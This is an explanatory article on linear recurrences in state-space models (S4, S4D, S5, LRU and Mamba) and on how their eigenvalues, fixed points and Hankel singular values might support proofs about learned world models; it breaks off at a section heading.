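# Linear recurrences in state-space models: what can be computed exactly, and whether it helps to verify learned world models

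## What is a linear recurrence, and why does it matter for proofs about a world model?

A linear recurrence updates a memory one step at a time by multiplying the old memory by a matrix and adding a term that depends on the current input. Control engineers have long described physical systems this way. Since about 2021, a family of neural networks called state-space models (SSMs) has also used this rule to update its memory when processing long sequences such as text or sensor logs. The rule appeals to people who want to prove things about a network because the rule's behaviour over thousands of steps follows from numbers stored among the parameters, whereas a nonlinear rule generally requires simulation and numerical search. It is less clear how much of this advantage remains inside a complete network, especially one that predicts an environment.

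A recurrent neural network reads a sequence of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and keeps a state $h_t$, a list of numbers that summarizes the inputs so far. At each step it applies the same learned function to the old state and the new input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In the classical version, $f$ multiplies the old state by one matrix and the input by another, adds the results, and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each entry of the sum. The squashing function makes the update nonlinear, and removing it gives a linear recurrence.

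Such a network is a world model when its inputs record an agent's observations and actions and its task is to predict what the environment does next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this prediction as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the agent's action. The paper traces the idea to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, and to later work by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a learned model. Some researchers now use the term for almost any general-purpose simulator, including video generators. The narrower definition suits proofs better because it specifies the model's inputs and outputs.

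Suppose a robot is in a room with a door and a switch. Pressing the switch opens the door. The swinging door could hit the robot if it is on the strip of floor in front of the doorway. At each step, the model receives the robot's position and action and predicts whether the door will be open. The robot cannot see the door from some parts of the room, so the model's state must retain some information about earlier presses.

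### Proving a property of a model

Verifying a property of this model means showing that it holds for every input sequence in a stated set, including sequences nobody tried. A natural property for the robot is that the model never predicts that the door is open while the robot is in the zone. A proof of this property covers only the model's predictions. If the real door jams, the proof is still valid, but the robot may get hit.

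Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose equipping AI systems with three components: a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They want proofs because testing can miss failures that an adversary or an unfamiliar situation later triggers. They point out that evaluators tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

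The proposal depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a proof about $n$ steps supports a confidence of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ in the real world. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, that bound is about 37%. They also rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no world model, and an ordinary recurrent network trained on the robot's logs would belong there too. A memory with a readable update rule might make the model a little less opaque, but it would not make the predictions more accurate.

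### Eigenvalues in one number

Suppose that the model's memory of the switch is a single number with the update

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the robot presses the switch at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the memory starts at 0. Suppose also that the model predicts an open door whenever $h_t$ exceeds 0.5. One press sets the state to 1, after which it runs 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. Seven steps after the press it has fallen to 0.48, and the model predicts a closed door.

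The factor 0.9 is the eigenvalue of this memory. An eigenvalue of a matrix $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$, so applying $A$ to a state along $v$ only multiplies it by $\lambda$. The set of all eigenvalues is the spectrum of the matrix. If the matrix is diagonal, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and each coordinate of the state evolves independently, with its own entry as the decay factor. If an eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1, the effect of old inputs fades. If it is exactly 1, the effect persists, and if it is above 1, the effect grows without limit. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the coordinate rotates by a fixed angle at every step, and the memory oscillates while it fades or grows.

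A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is constant. For a constant input $x$, the example's only fixed point is $h = 10x$, the solution of $h = 0.9h + x$. From any starting state, the distance to the fixed point is multiplied by 0.9 at each step.

These facts are enough to prove that the model never predicts an open door with the robot in the zone, provided the walk from the switch to the zone takes at least 29 steps. Repeated presses drive the state towards 10 but never reach it, and from any value below 10 the state falls under 0.5 within 29 steps once the pressing stops (10 × 0.9²⁹ is about 0.47). A tester who presses the switch only once might conclude that a walk of seven steps is long enough, because the state falls under 0.5 that quickly after a single press. The proof covers infinitely many sequences of actions and uses only the factor 0.9, the bound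 on the input and the threshold.

### Fixed points and linearization in nonlinear networks

If we put the squashing function back and change the factor, the update becomes $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. With no input, this memory has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.86. States near 0 drift away from it and states near either outer point settle there, so the network can hold "open" or "closed" indefinitely, which the fading memory above cannot do. But a single factor no longer describes the update. A small deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per step near 0 and shrinks to about 0.39 of its size per step near 0.86.

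Those two local factors come from linearization, which replaces a nonlinear update near a chosen state with its best linear approximation. For a state with many numbers, the approximation is a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues describe how small deviations grow, shrink or rotate. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation has the same qualitative behaviour as the nonlinear update near a fixed point, as long as no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds.

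With one number, a sketch of the curve shows every fixed point. With a thousand, someone has to search for them, and the standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They define a function that measures how fast the state is moving, in the present notation

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\lVert f(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. A standard optimizer then starts from a state that the network visited during normal operation and moves downhill on $q$. Because $q$ is not convex, a run can end in a valley whose floor lies above zero, so the search has to restart from many states. Sussillo and Barak keep some of those valleys too. Where $q$ is small but not zero, the state is a "slow point", and the linear approximation may still describe the network well over the time that its task takes.

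Their main demonstration used a network of 1,000 units that stored three independent bits, and an input pulse could flip each bit. The search started from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles, stable in every direction but one. By gradually weakening an input pulse, the researchers showed that the network passed close to a saddle when it moved from one memory to another. The remaining two points each had four unstable directions and no obvious use. A second network produced sine waves at any of 51 requested frequencies. The eigenvalues at a fixed point inside each oscillation matched the frequency the network generated, even though the network's states stayed far from that point.

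The method works well for understanding trained networks, and researchers still use it. It falls short as a basis for proof because nothing in the search shows that 26 is the full number, and more computing does not obviously fix this. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) write in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that the approach comes with "no guarantees", and Sussillo co-wrote both papers. Researchers also have to judge how many starting states to use. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each of two network rhythms. The searches don't sample evenly either. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022), repeated runs on chaotic networks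 found fixed points with certain features more often than others.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives an exact method for finding the fixed points of piecewise-linear networks with a low-rank recurrent matrix. It solves a system of linear equations in each region that the state can reach. On a network known to have 17 fixed points, an approximate search with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some. The number of regions may become too large for the exact method once the rank is moderate. Its exactness seems to depend on the network being linear in each region.

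Even a complete list of fixed points would not show which one to linearize around when the state is somewhere in between, as Smith and colleagues point out. When they took the nearest one and ran the linear approximation forward, errors accumulated until the approximate trajectory left the true one, so for this method they could only compare predictions one step ahead. They then trained a second network alongside the first to pick the expansion point at every step. The resulting linear system followed whole trajectories with much less error, but the training only penalizes its disagreement with the first network and sets no bound on it. These limitations are acceptable for explaining how the robot's model remembers the switch, but not for proving the door property, since a fixed point that the search missed could be the one at which the model predicts an open door with the robot standing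 in the zone.

### An update that is already linear

In a linear recurrence the state enters only through multiplication by a matrix:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ may depend on the input in any way. Once the input is given, the Jacobian is $A(x_t)$ at every state, so linearization is exact. If two copies of the memory run on the same inputs from different starting states, the difference between them after $t$ steps is exactly $A(x_t)\cdots A(x_1)$ times the initial difference. For a nonlinear network, a formula of this kind holds only for small differences. Fixed points can also be found without a search, because with the input held constant they are the solutions of a system of linear equations. That system has exactly one solution unless 1 is an eigenvalue of $A$.

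Researchers adopted this update for speed, and any benefit to verification was a by-product. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, showed that a computer can process the steps of a linear recurrence in parallel during training, whereas it must process those of a nonlinear recurrence one after another. S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, took its linear rule from continuous-time control theory and did well on tasks with very long sequences. Successors such as S4D and S5 simplified its matrix to a diagonal one. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) of Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, reached similar accuracy by changing an ordinary recurrent network step by step until its memory was linear, diagonal and stable. S4, its successors and the LRU have a fixed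 core, meaning that the recurrence matrix is the same at every step. Mamba, by Gu and Tri Dao, has a gated core, whose matrix the network recomputes from each input. Mamba-2 simplified that matrix further to speed up training. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, gave the gated core complex numbers, so that its memory can rotate as well as fade. The "recurrent state-space model" in the Dreamer agents, a well-known series of world-model systems, is not a linear recurrence despite its similar name, because its memory is a nonlinear gated network.

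In the LRU experiments, Orvieto and colleagues removed the tanh from the recurrence of a six-layer network and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.2% on images presented as a sequence of pixels, and from 43.9% to 50.4% on nested list operations, with smaller gains on two text tasks. On the two hardest tasks of the benchmark, neither version did better than guessing until the researchers also changed how they set and scaled the recurrence's parameters. They explain the gains by saying that the network does not need a nonlinear recurrence when there are nonlinear functions between its layers, and they argue that such a stack can approximate highly nonlinear systems. This only partly helps anyone who hopes for easy proofs, because the recurrence is now linear but the network still relies on the nonlinear functions between its layers for everything that a linear system cannot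 do.

Three features of real models may therefore spoil the advantage. The first is gating. When the matrix changes with every input, as in Mamba, no single spectrum describes the memory. The second is nonlinear layers. The prediction "door open" is computed from the state through several of them, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*, describe the whole architecture as a chain of linear systems, each followed by a fixed nonlinear function. The third feature, self-generated inputs, matters most for a world model. In a rollout the model runs forward on its own predictions, so $x_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, and an update that was linear in the state for given inputs is no longer linear. A planner needs a rollout to predict, for example, what would happen if the robot pressed the switch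 and then walked to the zone.

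## What can be read off the spectrum when the recurrence is fixed?

None of these three complications arises in the simplest case, a single core whose matrix never changes and whose inputs come from outside. Its update and output are

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t,$$

where $B$ writes the input into the state and $C$ reads out the signal $y_t$ that the rest of the network receives. Most questions about such a core have a closed-form answer.

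### Unrolling the recurrence

Substituting the update into itself again and again turns the state into a sum over past inputs:

$$h_t = A^t h_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} A^j B\,x_{t-j}.$$

An input from $j$ steps ago adds $A^jBx_{t-j}$ to the state. Inputs do not interact, so one press of the robot's switch adds the same amount whether or not there are other presses around it. The numbers $CA^jB$ for $j = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ form the core's kernel, which control engineers call the impulse response. Each number is the output $j$ steps after a single input of size 1. Two cores with the same kernel compute the same function from a zero starting state, even if their matrices differ.

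Diagonalizing the matrix makes its powers easy to interpret. If $A = V\Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors, then $A^j = V\Lambda^jV^{-1}$. In the coordinates $z = V^{-1}h$, each entry evolves alone:

$$z_{t,i} = \lambda_i^{\,t}\, z_{0,i} + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \lambda_i^{\,j}\,(V^{-1}B\,x_{t-j})_i.$$

A few matrices cannot be diagonalized, but Orvieto and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to their entries makes them diagonalizable. According to Rochau's *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), the matrices in S4D, S5 and the LRU can always be diagonalized, but the matrix S4 learns may not be. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, whose imaginary parts cancel in the output. S5 therefore stores only one eigenvalue from each pair, as its original paper, *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence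 Modeling* (2022), explains.

### Reading one eigenvalue

Write an eigenvalue as $\lambda = re^{i\theta}$, with absolute value $r$ and angle $\theta$. After $j$ steps, the trace of an input in that coordinate has shrunk by the factor $r^j$ and turned through the angle $j\theta$. Since $r^j = e^{-j/\tau}$ with

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln r},$$

The coordinate's memory length $\tau$ is the number of steps after which about 37% of the trace remains. The trace returns to its original direction every $2\pi/|\theta|$ steps, which is its period.

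For $\lambda = 0.99\,e^{i\pi/8}$, the memory length is 99.5 steps and the period is 16 steps. The trace loses about 15% of its size every period, halves in 69 steps and falls below 1% of its initial size after 459.

Suppose the switch in the robot's room starts a timer that opens the door for a moment every 16 steps. A model could follow the timer with this single coordinate by predicting an open door whenever the real part exceeds 0.5. After one press, the real part peaks at steps 16, 32, 48 and 64, with heights 0.85, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.53. The peak at step 80 reaches only 0.45, so we can tell without running the model that it will predict a closed door from step 65 onwards, while the real one keeps opening.

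The same two numbers determine how the coordinate responds to sustained inputs. A constant input of 1 drives it to the resting value $1/(1-\lambda)$, whose absolute value is only about 2.6 because contributions from different parts of the cycle cancel. If the eigenvalue were the real number 0.99, the resting value would be 100. But a wave of height 1 and period 16 builds the rotating coordinate up to about 50.

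### One resting state for each input

For a whole core, with the input held at $x$, the fixed point is

$$h^* = (I-A)^{-1}Bx.$$

The inverse exists because a stable core cannot have 1 as an eigenvalue. After $t$ steps, two copies with different starting states differ by $A^t(h_0 - h_0')$, which goes to zero, so every starting state leads to the same resting state.

A stable fixed linear core therefore has only one attractor, however many coordinates it has. The tanh memory, by contrast, had two stable states, and Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network had eight.

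Nonlinear layers on top do not change this. If the network's input is constant, the first core settles, so the output of the function after it settles too, and the same happens at each later core. Bonassi and colleagues prove a stronger property for stacks whose nonlinear functions have bounded slope. If every core is stable, the whole network is incrementally input-to-state stable, which means that two copies with different starting states converge when they receive the same inputs, and that if their inputs differ by a bounded amount, so do their states. Both arguments require inputs that come from outside the network, so they do not carry over to a rollout.

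An eigenvalue of exactly 1 is the exception. With no input, a coordinate with this eigenvalue keeps whatever value it holds, so every value is a resting state. But it does not correct errors, so a small disturbance stays in the memory permanently, whereas the tanh memory returns to 0.86.

If one press opened the robot's door permanently, a model with a stable fixed core could represent that fact only for a limited time. With an eigenvalue of 0.9999, the memory length is about 10,000 steps, which may be longer than any rollout a planner needs. The restriction helps with proofs, because the model cannot have a hidden second attractor in which it predicts an open door forever. However, it also prevents the model from representing some simple rooms over an unlimited horizon.

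### How the architectures set their eigenvalues

S4, S4D and S5 define their cores in continuous time, as a differential equation $h'(t) = \tilde A h(t) + \tilde B x(t)$, and use a step size $\Delta$ to convert it into a step-by-step update. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), a control-theory survey, gives the rule for S4D. The conversion $A = e^{\Delta\tilde A}$ is exact if the input stays constant between steps, and it turns an eigenvalue $a$ of $\tilde A$ into $\lambda = e^{\Delta a}$. The real part of $a$ sets the decay, with memory length $1/(\Delta\,|\mathrm{Re}\,a|)$, and the imaginary part sets the rotation, with period $2\pi/(\Delta\,|\mathrm{Im}\,a|)$. The core is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of $\tilde A$ has a negative real part.

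S4D-Lin, a common initialization, sets $a_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$. With a step size of $\Delta = 0.01$, every coordinate has a memory length of 200 steps, and coordinate $n$ has a period of $200/n$ steps. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) stresses that the step size affects both the memory length and the period, and that training adjusts it too. In S5, the step can also scale with the elapsed time between two observations, according to *TIDES* (2026), so the decay per step of an S5 core may vary with that time even though its continuous-time eigenvalues stay fixed.

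The continuous-time values can also give the wrong period. With the same step size, coordinate 150 appears to have a period of 1.33 steps. But its angle per step is $1.5\pi$, which is the same rotation as $-0.5\pi$, so the coordinate turns backwards with a period of four steps. Bonassi and colleagues warn about this effect, called aliasing, which begins once the angle per step exceeds $\pi$. They add that the usual initializations of S4, S4D and S5 do not in general prevent it. Computing the period from the eigenvalues of the step-by-step matrix avoids the error.

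S4 starts from a special matrix. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, took it from an earlier theory called HiPPO, in which the state stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the input history and gives recent inputs more weight. In an earlier model, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix had raised accuracy on handwritten digits, presented pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%. Multiplying by a full matrix thousands of times is slow, so S4 writes the HiPPO matrix, in suitable coordinates, as

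$$\tilde A = \Lambda - PQ^*,$$

a diagonal matrix minus a correction of rank one, and trains $\Lambda$, $P$ and $Q$. The star denotes the conjugate transpose. Because of the correction, the entries of $\Lambda$ are not the eigenvalues of $\tilde A$, and someone who wants the spectrum of a trained S4 core has to compute it numerically.

Ankit Gupta later found that S4 works almost as well without the correction. His model, the diagonal state space (DSS), puts no constraint on the real parts. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, judged that sufficient for simple tasks with sequences of fixed length but risky elsewhere. Their own S4D sets each eigenvalue to

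$$a = -\exp(\alpha) + i\beta,$$

whose real part is negative for every real $\alpha$. They also allow other functions in place of the exponential, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU the real part can be exactly 0, and then the coordinate does not decay.

Sources disagree on whether S5 is guaranteed to stay stable during training. Bonassi and colleagues list it with the same negative exponential as S4D, while *Scaling Up Resonate-and-Fire Networks for Fast Deep Learning* (2025) warns that training could push an S5 eigenvalue out of the stable region. The guarantee probably depends on whether the implementation enforces the constraint. *AIRE-Prune* (2026), which proposes a way to remove states from S5-type cores, says their diagonal form keeps them stable by construction, but as DSS shows, this is true only if the diagonal entries are constrained.

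The LRU skips continuous time and sets the step-by-step eigenvalue directly:

$$\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu) + i\theta), \qquad |\lambda| = \exp(-\exp(\nu)).$$

For every real $\nu$ the absolute value lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the memory length is $e^{-\nu}$. Setting $\nu = -4.6$ gives the absolute value of 0.99 used in the worked example. The strict bounds hold in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the computed absolute value rounds to exactly 1 once $\nu$ falls below about −17.3, which corresponds to a memory length of more than 30 million steps.

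Orvieto and colleagues needed eigenvalues of magnitude close to 1 for long memories, but these can make the state large. A random input of variance 1 drives a coordinate with $|\lambda| = 0.99$ to a mean square of $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$, about 50. They therefore multiply the input to each coordinate by a trainable factor $\gamma$ that starts at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$, which is 0.14 in this example.

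Their experiments suggest that the constraint improves accuracy as well as stability. In Pathfinder, the network reads an image pixel by pixel and has to decide whether a line connects two points. Forcing the eigenvalues to be stable raised accuracy on this task from 65.4% to 93.5%. Path-X, a version with sequences of about 16,000 pixels, also required the input scaling and starting angles no larger than $\pi/10$, which means periods of at least 20 steps. With all three, the LRU reached 94.2%. When the starting angles were spread over the full circle, the network attended to short, local patterns, and in their account training could not undo this.

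### The audio generator that became unstable

The original S4 has no such constraint. *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SaShiMi, a network of S4 layers that generates sound one sample at a time, with each sample depending on the previous ones. Training went smoothly, but the trained S4 matrices generally had at least one eigenvalue whose real part was not negative, and generation became unstable.

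Goel and colleagues explain that S4 applies its kernel to a whole recording at once during training, and multiplies the state by $A$ repeatedly only during generation. A slight instability can also go unnoticed within a clip of fixed length. An eigenvalue of 1.00001 amplifies a signal about 3.6-fold over the 128,000 samples (eight seconds) of a SaShiMi training clip, but about 360,000-fold over eighty seconds.

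Their repair ties the two halves of the correction together, so that the matrix becomes $\tilde A = \Lambda - pp^*$. If every entry of $\Lambda$ has a negative real part, then so does every eigenvalue $\mu$ of $\tilde A$. For an eigenvector $v$ of length 1,

$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mu = v^*(\tilde A + \tilde A^*)v = v^*(\Lambda+\Lambda^*)v - 2\,|p^*v|^2 < 0.$$

The first term is negative because of the condition on $\Lambda$, and the second can only lower the sum. The proof uses only the signs of the diagonal entries, without computing eigenvalues. The HiPPO matrix fits the tied form, so S4 can still be initialized with it.

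In a small test on piano music, freezing the HiPPO matrix gave a loss of 1.445 bits per sample. Training the untied matrix lowered the loss to 1.420 but made generation unstable. Training the tied matrix gave 1.419 with stable generation, so tying did not measurably increase the loss. Goel and colleagues left $\Lambda$ unconstrained and still obtained stable models, but guaranteeing stability requires constraining $\Lambda$.

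Researchers also train world models on recordings and then run them forward step by step, so these models could fail in the same way. Checking the spectrum before the first rollout would detect the problem.

| Core | Trained parameters | Eigenvalues visible in the parameters? | Stable for every parameter value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, original | $\Lambda, P, Q$ | No | No |
| S4, tied form | $\Lambda, p$ | No | Yes, if a constraint keeps the real parts of $\Lambda$ negative |
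| DSS | real and imaginary parts | Yes | No |
| S4D | $\alpha, \beta$ | Yes | Yes with the exponential; with ReLU a real part can be 0 |
| S5 | real and imaginary parts | Yes | Only if the implementation enforces it |
| LRU | $\nu, \theta$ | Yes | Yes |

### What the eigenvalues leave out

A stable spectrum guarantees that the state decays eventually. It does not rule out growth on the way. Consider

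$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8. From the state $(0, 1)$ the first coordinate after $j$ steps is $100\,(0.9^j - 0.8^j)$. It climbs to 26.9 at step 6 and does not drop below 1 until step 44. If the robot's model compared this coordinate with its threshold of 0.5, a disturbance of only 0.02 in the other coordinate would be enough to produce a false "door open".

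The growth comes from the eigenvectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(-100, 1)$, which are almost parallel. The starting state is the sum of two components that nearly cancel, each about a hundred times its size. The components shrink at different rates, so they soon stop cancelling. A normal matrix, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, cannot produce such growth.

Gu, Goel and Ré describe the HiPPO matrix as "highly non-normal" and show that the matrix $V$ that diagonalizes it has entries as large as $2^{4N/3}$ for a state of size $N$. (Their formula for $V$ holds up to the sign and scale of each row, which does not affect the exponential growth.) For $N = 64$ that is about $5 \times 10^{25}$, while double-precision arithmetic is accurate to about 16 digits. Diagonalization is therefore exact in theory but useless in practice because of rounding error, which is why S4 keeps the low-rank correction. Computed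 eigenvalues can also be inaccurate, since the standard bound on how far rounding errors can shift them grows with the condition number of $V$. The sign argument of Goel and colleagues avoids this problem.

*Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (2023) perturbs the HiPPO matrix slightly and diagonalizes the result, so the eigenvalues are those of a nearby matrix. DSS and S4D instead drop the correction, which changes the matrix far more. The HiPPO matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, all real. Without the correction, the eigenvalues are complex with real part $-\tfrac12$. The S4D paper nevertheless proves that the two kernels agree in the limit of infinite state size, so two cores can behave almost identically with completely different spectra.

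A diagonal core has perpendicular eigenvectors, so no coordinate of its state grows when the input is zero. The output still can. With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, input weights of 1 and output weights of 100 and −100, the kernel is $100\,(0.9^j-0.8^j)$, exactly the growth of the triangular example. The cancellation has moved from the eigenvectors into $C$. For a diagonal core anyone can bound it directly,

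$$|CA^jB| \;\le\; \sum_i |C_iB_i|\,|\lambda_i|^j,$$

although the bound is loose when the terms cancel. At $j = 0$ it gives 200 here, where the true value is 0. A reading of the spectrum should therefore always include the input and output weights.

### What complex eigenvalues add

Large cancelling weights also appear when a core with only real eigenvalues has to produce an oscillation. The kernel of a real diagonal core is a sum of $n$ decaying exponentials. Sampled at every second step, this sum can change sign only about $n$ times, whereas the contribution of a single complex eigenvalue keeps changing sign until it decays away.

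Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024) turned this into a lower bound in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models*. The bound applies to a single complex coordinate whose angle has a sine of at least 0.2 in absolute value (so it is not too close to a multiple of $\pi$), whose input and output weights have a product of at least 1, and whose trace keeps at least half its size for $t$ steps. To match this coordinate's kernel over those $t$ steps with a total absolute error of at most $\varepsilon$, a real diagonal core needs at least $\lfloor t/9 \rfloor - 1 - 4\varepsilon$ coordinates.

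For the worked example, whose trace halves in 69 steps, this requires only about six coordinates. If the eigenvalue's absolute value rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, $t$ can be as large as 6,931, and the real core needs at least 765 coordinates even with a total error of 1.

Ran-Milo and colleagues show that size alone does not solve the problem. For many targets, including a delayed copy of the input, a basic oscillation and, with high probability, a random kernel, either the number of coordinates or the size of the weights in the real core must grow exponentially with $t$. For the complex core, both grow at most linearly. Exponentially large weights are hard to reach by gradient descent, and they would make the bound above useless.

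The theorems concern real diagonal cores. A real matrix built from $2\times2$ rotation blocks has the same eigenvalues as a complex diagonal one and is just as expressive. Experiments on gated cores such as Mamba's gave mixed results, and on some tasks the real version matched or outperformed the complex one.

### A smaller core with an error bound

The spectrum also does not show which parts of the memory matter to the output. A coordinate with a very long memory may receive almost no input or have no effect on the output. Hankel singular values, a standard tool of control theory, rank the parts of the memory using $A$, $B$ and $C$ together.

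For a real stable core, two matrices called Gramians solve the equations

$$P = APA^\top + BB^\top, \qquad Q = A^\top QA + C^\top C.$$

$P$ measures how strongly inputs excite each direction of the state, and $Q$ measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. A system with a single coordinate, input weight $b$ and output weight $c$ has one Hankel singular value, $\sigma = |bc|/(1-\lambda^2)$. If $\lambda = 0.99$ and $bc = 0.001$, the coordinate has a long memory but very little influence, since $\sigma$ is about 0.05.

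A procedure called balanced truncation changes coordinates so that each direction is as easy to excite as it is to observe, and then keeps the $r$ directions with the largest values. The reduced core remains stable, and its output $\hat y$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat y - y \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\,\lVert x \rVert_2 \sum_{i>r} \sigma_i,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole sequence. The bound holds for every input sequence, so it is a certificate for the core.

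This can shorten a proof. Suppose the discarded values sum to 0.001 and the robot's input never exceeds 1 in size. Over 10,000 steps the norm of the input is at most 100, so the reduced output differs from the full one by at most 0.2 at any step. To prove that the full core's output stays below the threshold of 0.5, it is enough to prove that the reduced core's output stays below 0.3. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 0.5 after 62,500 steps, leaving no margin. For longer horizons, one would instead bound the error by the sum of the absolute differences between the two kernels, which stays finite.

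Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that the Hankel singular values of cores trained the usual way decay slowly, which leaves few small enough to discard. They added the sum of these values to the training loss so that the optimizer concentrates the memory in few directions. They also built $A$ from $2\times2$ rotation blocks, which reduces the computation needed for the Gramians from the cube of the state size to its square.

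They then removed a given share of the state dimensions and measured test accuracy, taking the median of three runs for their own method. The table compares that method with the same network trained without the penalty.

| Task | Share removed | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images as pixel sequences | 80% | 81.4% | 21.1% |
| Handwritten digits as pixel sequences | 80% | 98.9% | 11.1% |
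| Sentiment of film reviews | 90% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| Path-X | 60% | 87.7% | 56.1% |
| Path-X | 80% | 54.0% | 50.2% |

The gains are large but uneven. On Path-X, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the benefit had almost disappeared when 80% of the state was removed. On the shorter Pathfinder task, the penalty barely changed the singular values, and accuracy was only 65.9% with 60% of the state removed. On film reviews, some earlier pruning methods did slightly better when 60% or 70% was removed but fell far behind at 90%.

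These accuracies were measured on test data. The error bound applies to one core at a time and does not by itself extend through the nonlinear functions to the network's final prediction. The method must also be applied during training, because no linear change of coordinates can alter the Hankel singular values of a trained core. Schwerdtner and colleagues leave cores whose matrix varies over time, such as Mamba's, to future work.

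## What remains readable when the input controls the decay?

Mamba's decay rates are still trained parameters, as in S4D, although no single spectrum describes its memory. At each step the network computes a timescale from the input, and the state decays at the fixed rates for that length of time. A simple bound on the size of the state therefore still holds. Memory lengths can be read directly from the spectrum of a fixed core, but in Mamba they depend on the whole sequence of inputs.

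### Mamba's update

Before the recurrence starts, a Mamba block normalizes the input vector, maps it linearly to a set of channels, mixes each channel's current value with its last few through a short convolution, and applies a smooth nonlinear function. Each channel then has its own small core. In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, Humphries and Midgley (2026) trained small examples with 128 channels and 16 state coordinates per channel.

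The core's matrix $A$ is diagonal, and its entries are negative numbers that stay fixed after training. Take one coordinate and write its entry as $-\kappa$, so that $\kappa > 0$ is its decay rate. From the prepared input, the block computes a number $z_t$ and turns it into the timescale

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(z_t) = \ln(1+e^{z_t}),$$

which is positive for every real $z_t$. All coordinates of a channel share this timescale. The decay factor of our coordinate is $\lambda_t = e^{-\kappa\Delta_t}$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1.

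The block also computes the signal $b_t$ that it writes into the coordinate, by multiplying the channel's input by a weight that itself depends on the input. Mamba's update solves the differential equation $h' = -\kappa h + b_t$ over a time $\Delta_t$, with $b_t$ constant:

$$h_t = e^{-\kappa\Delta_t}h_{t-1} + \frac{1-e^{-\kappa\Delta_t}}{\kappa}\,b_t.$$

If the input never changed, the coordinate would settle at $c_t = b_t/\kappa$. Writing the update in terms of this target gives a weighted average of the old state and the target:

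$$h_t = \lambda_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,c_t.$$

A timescale near zero leaves almost all the weight on the old state, and a large one replaces it with the target. For $\kappa = 1$ the weight on the target is $e^{z_t}/(1+e^{z_t})$, the same logistic function that older gated recurrent networks use for their gates, as Gu and Dao pointed out in the Mamba paper. Mamba's gate depends only on the inputs, while the gate in those older networks also depends on the old state, which makes their update nonlinear.

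A Mamba memory for the robot's switch could use $\kappa = 1$, with a target of 1 and a timescale of 5 when the robot presses the switch, and a target of 0 and a timescale of 0.01 otherwise. One press takes the state from 0 to 0.993. Without another press, the state then loses about 1% per step and falls below the threshold of 0.5 after 69 steps.

### The state stays inside the interval of its targets

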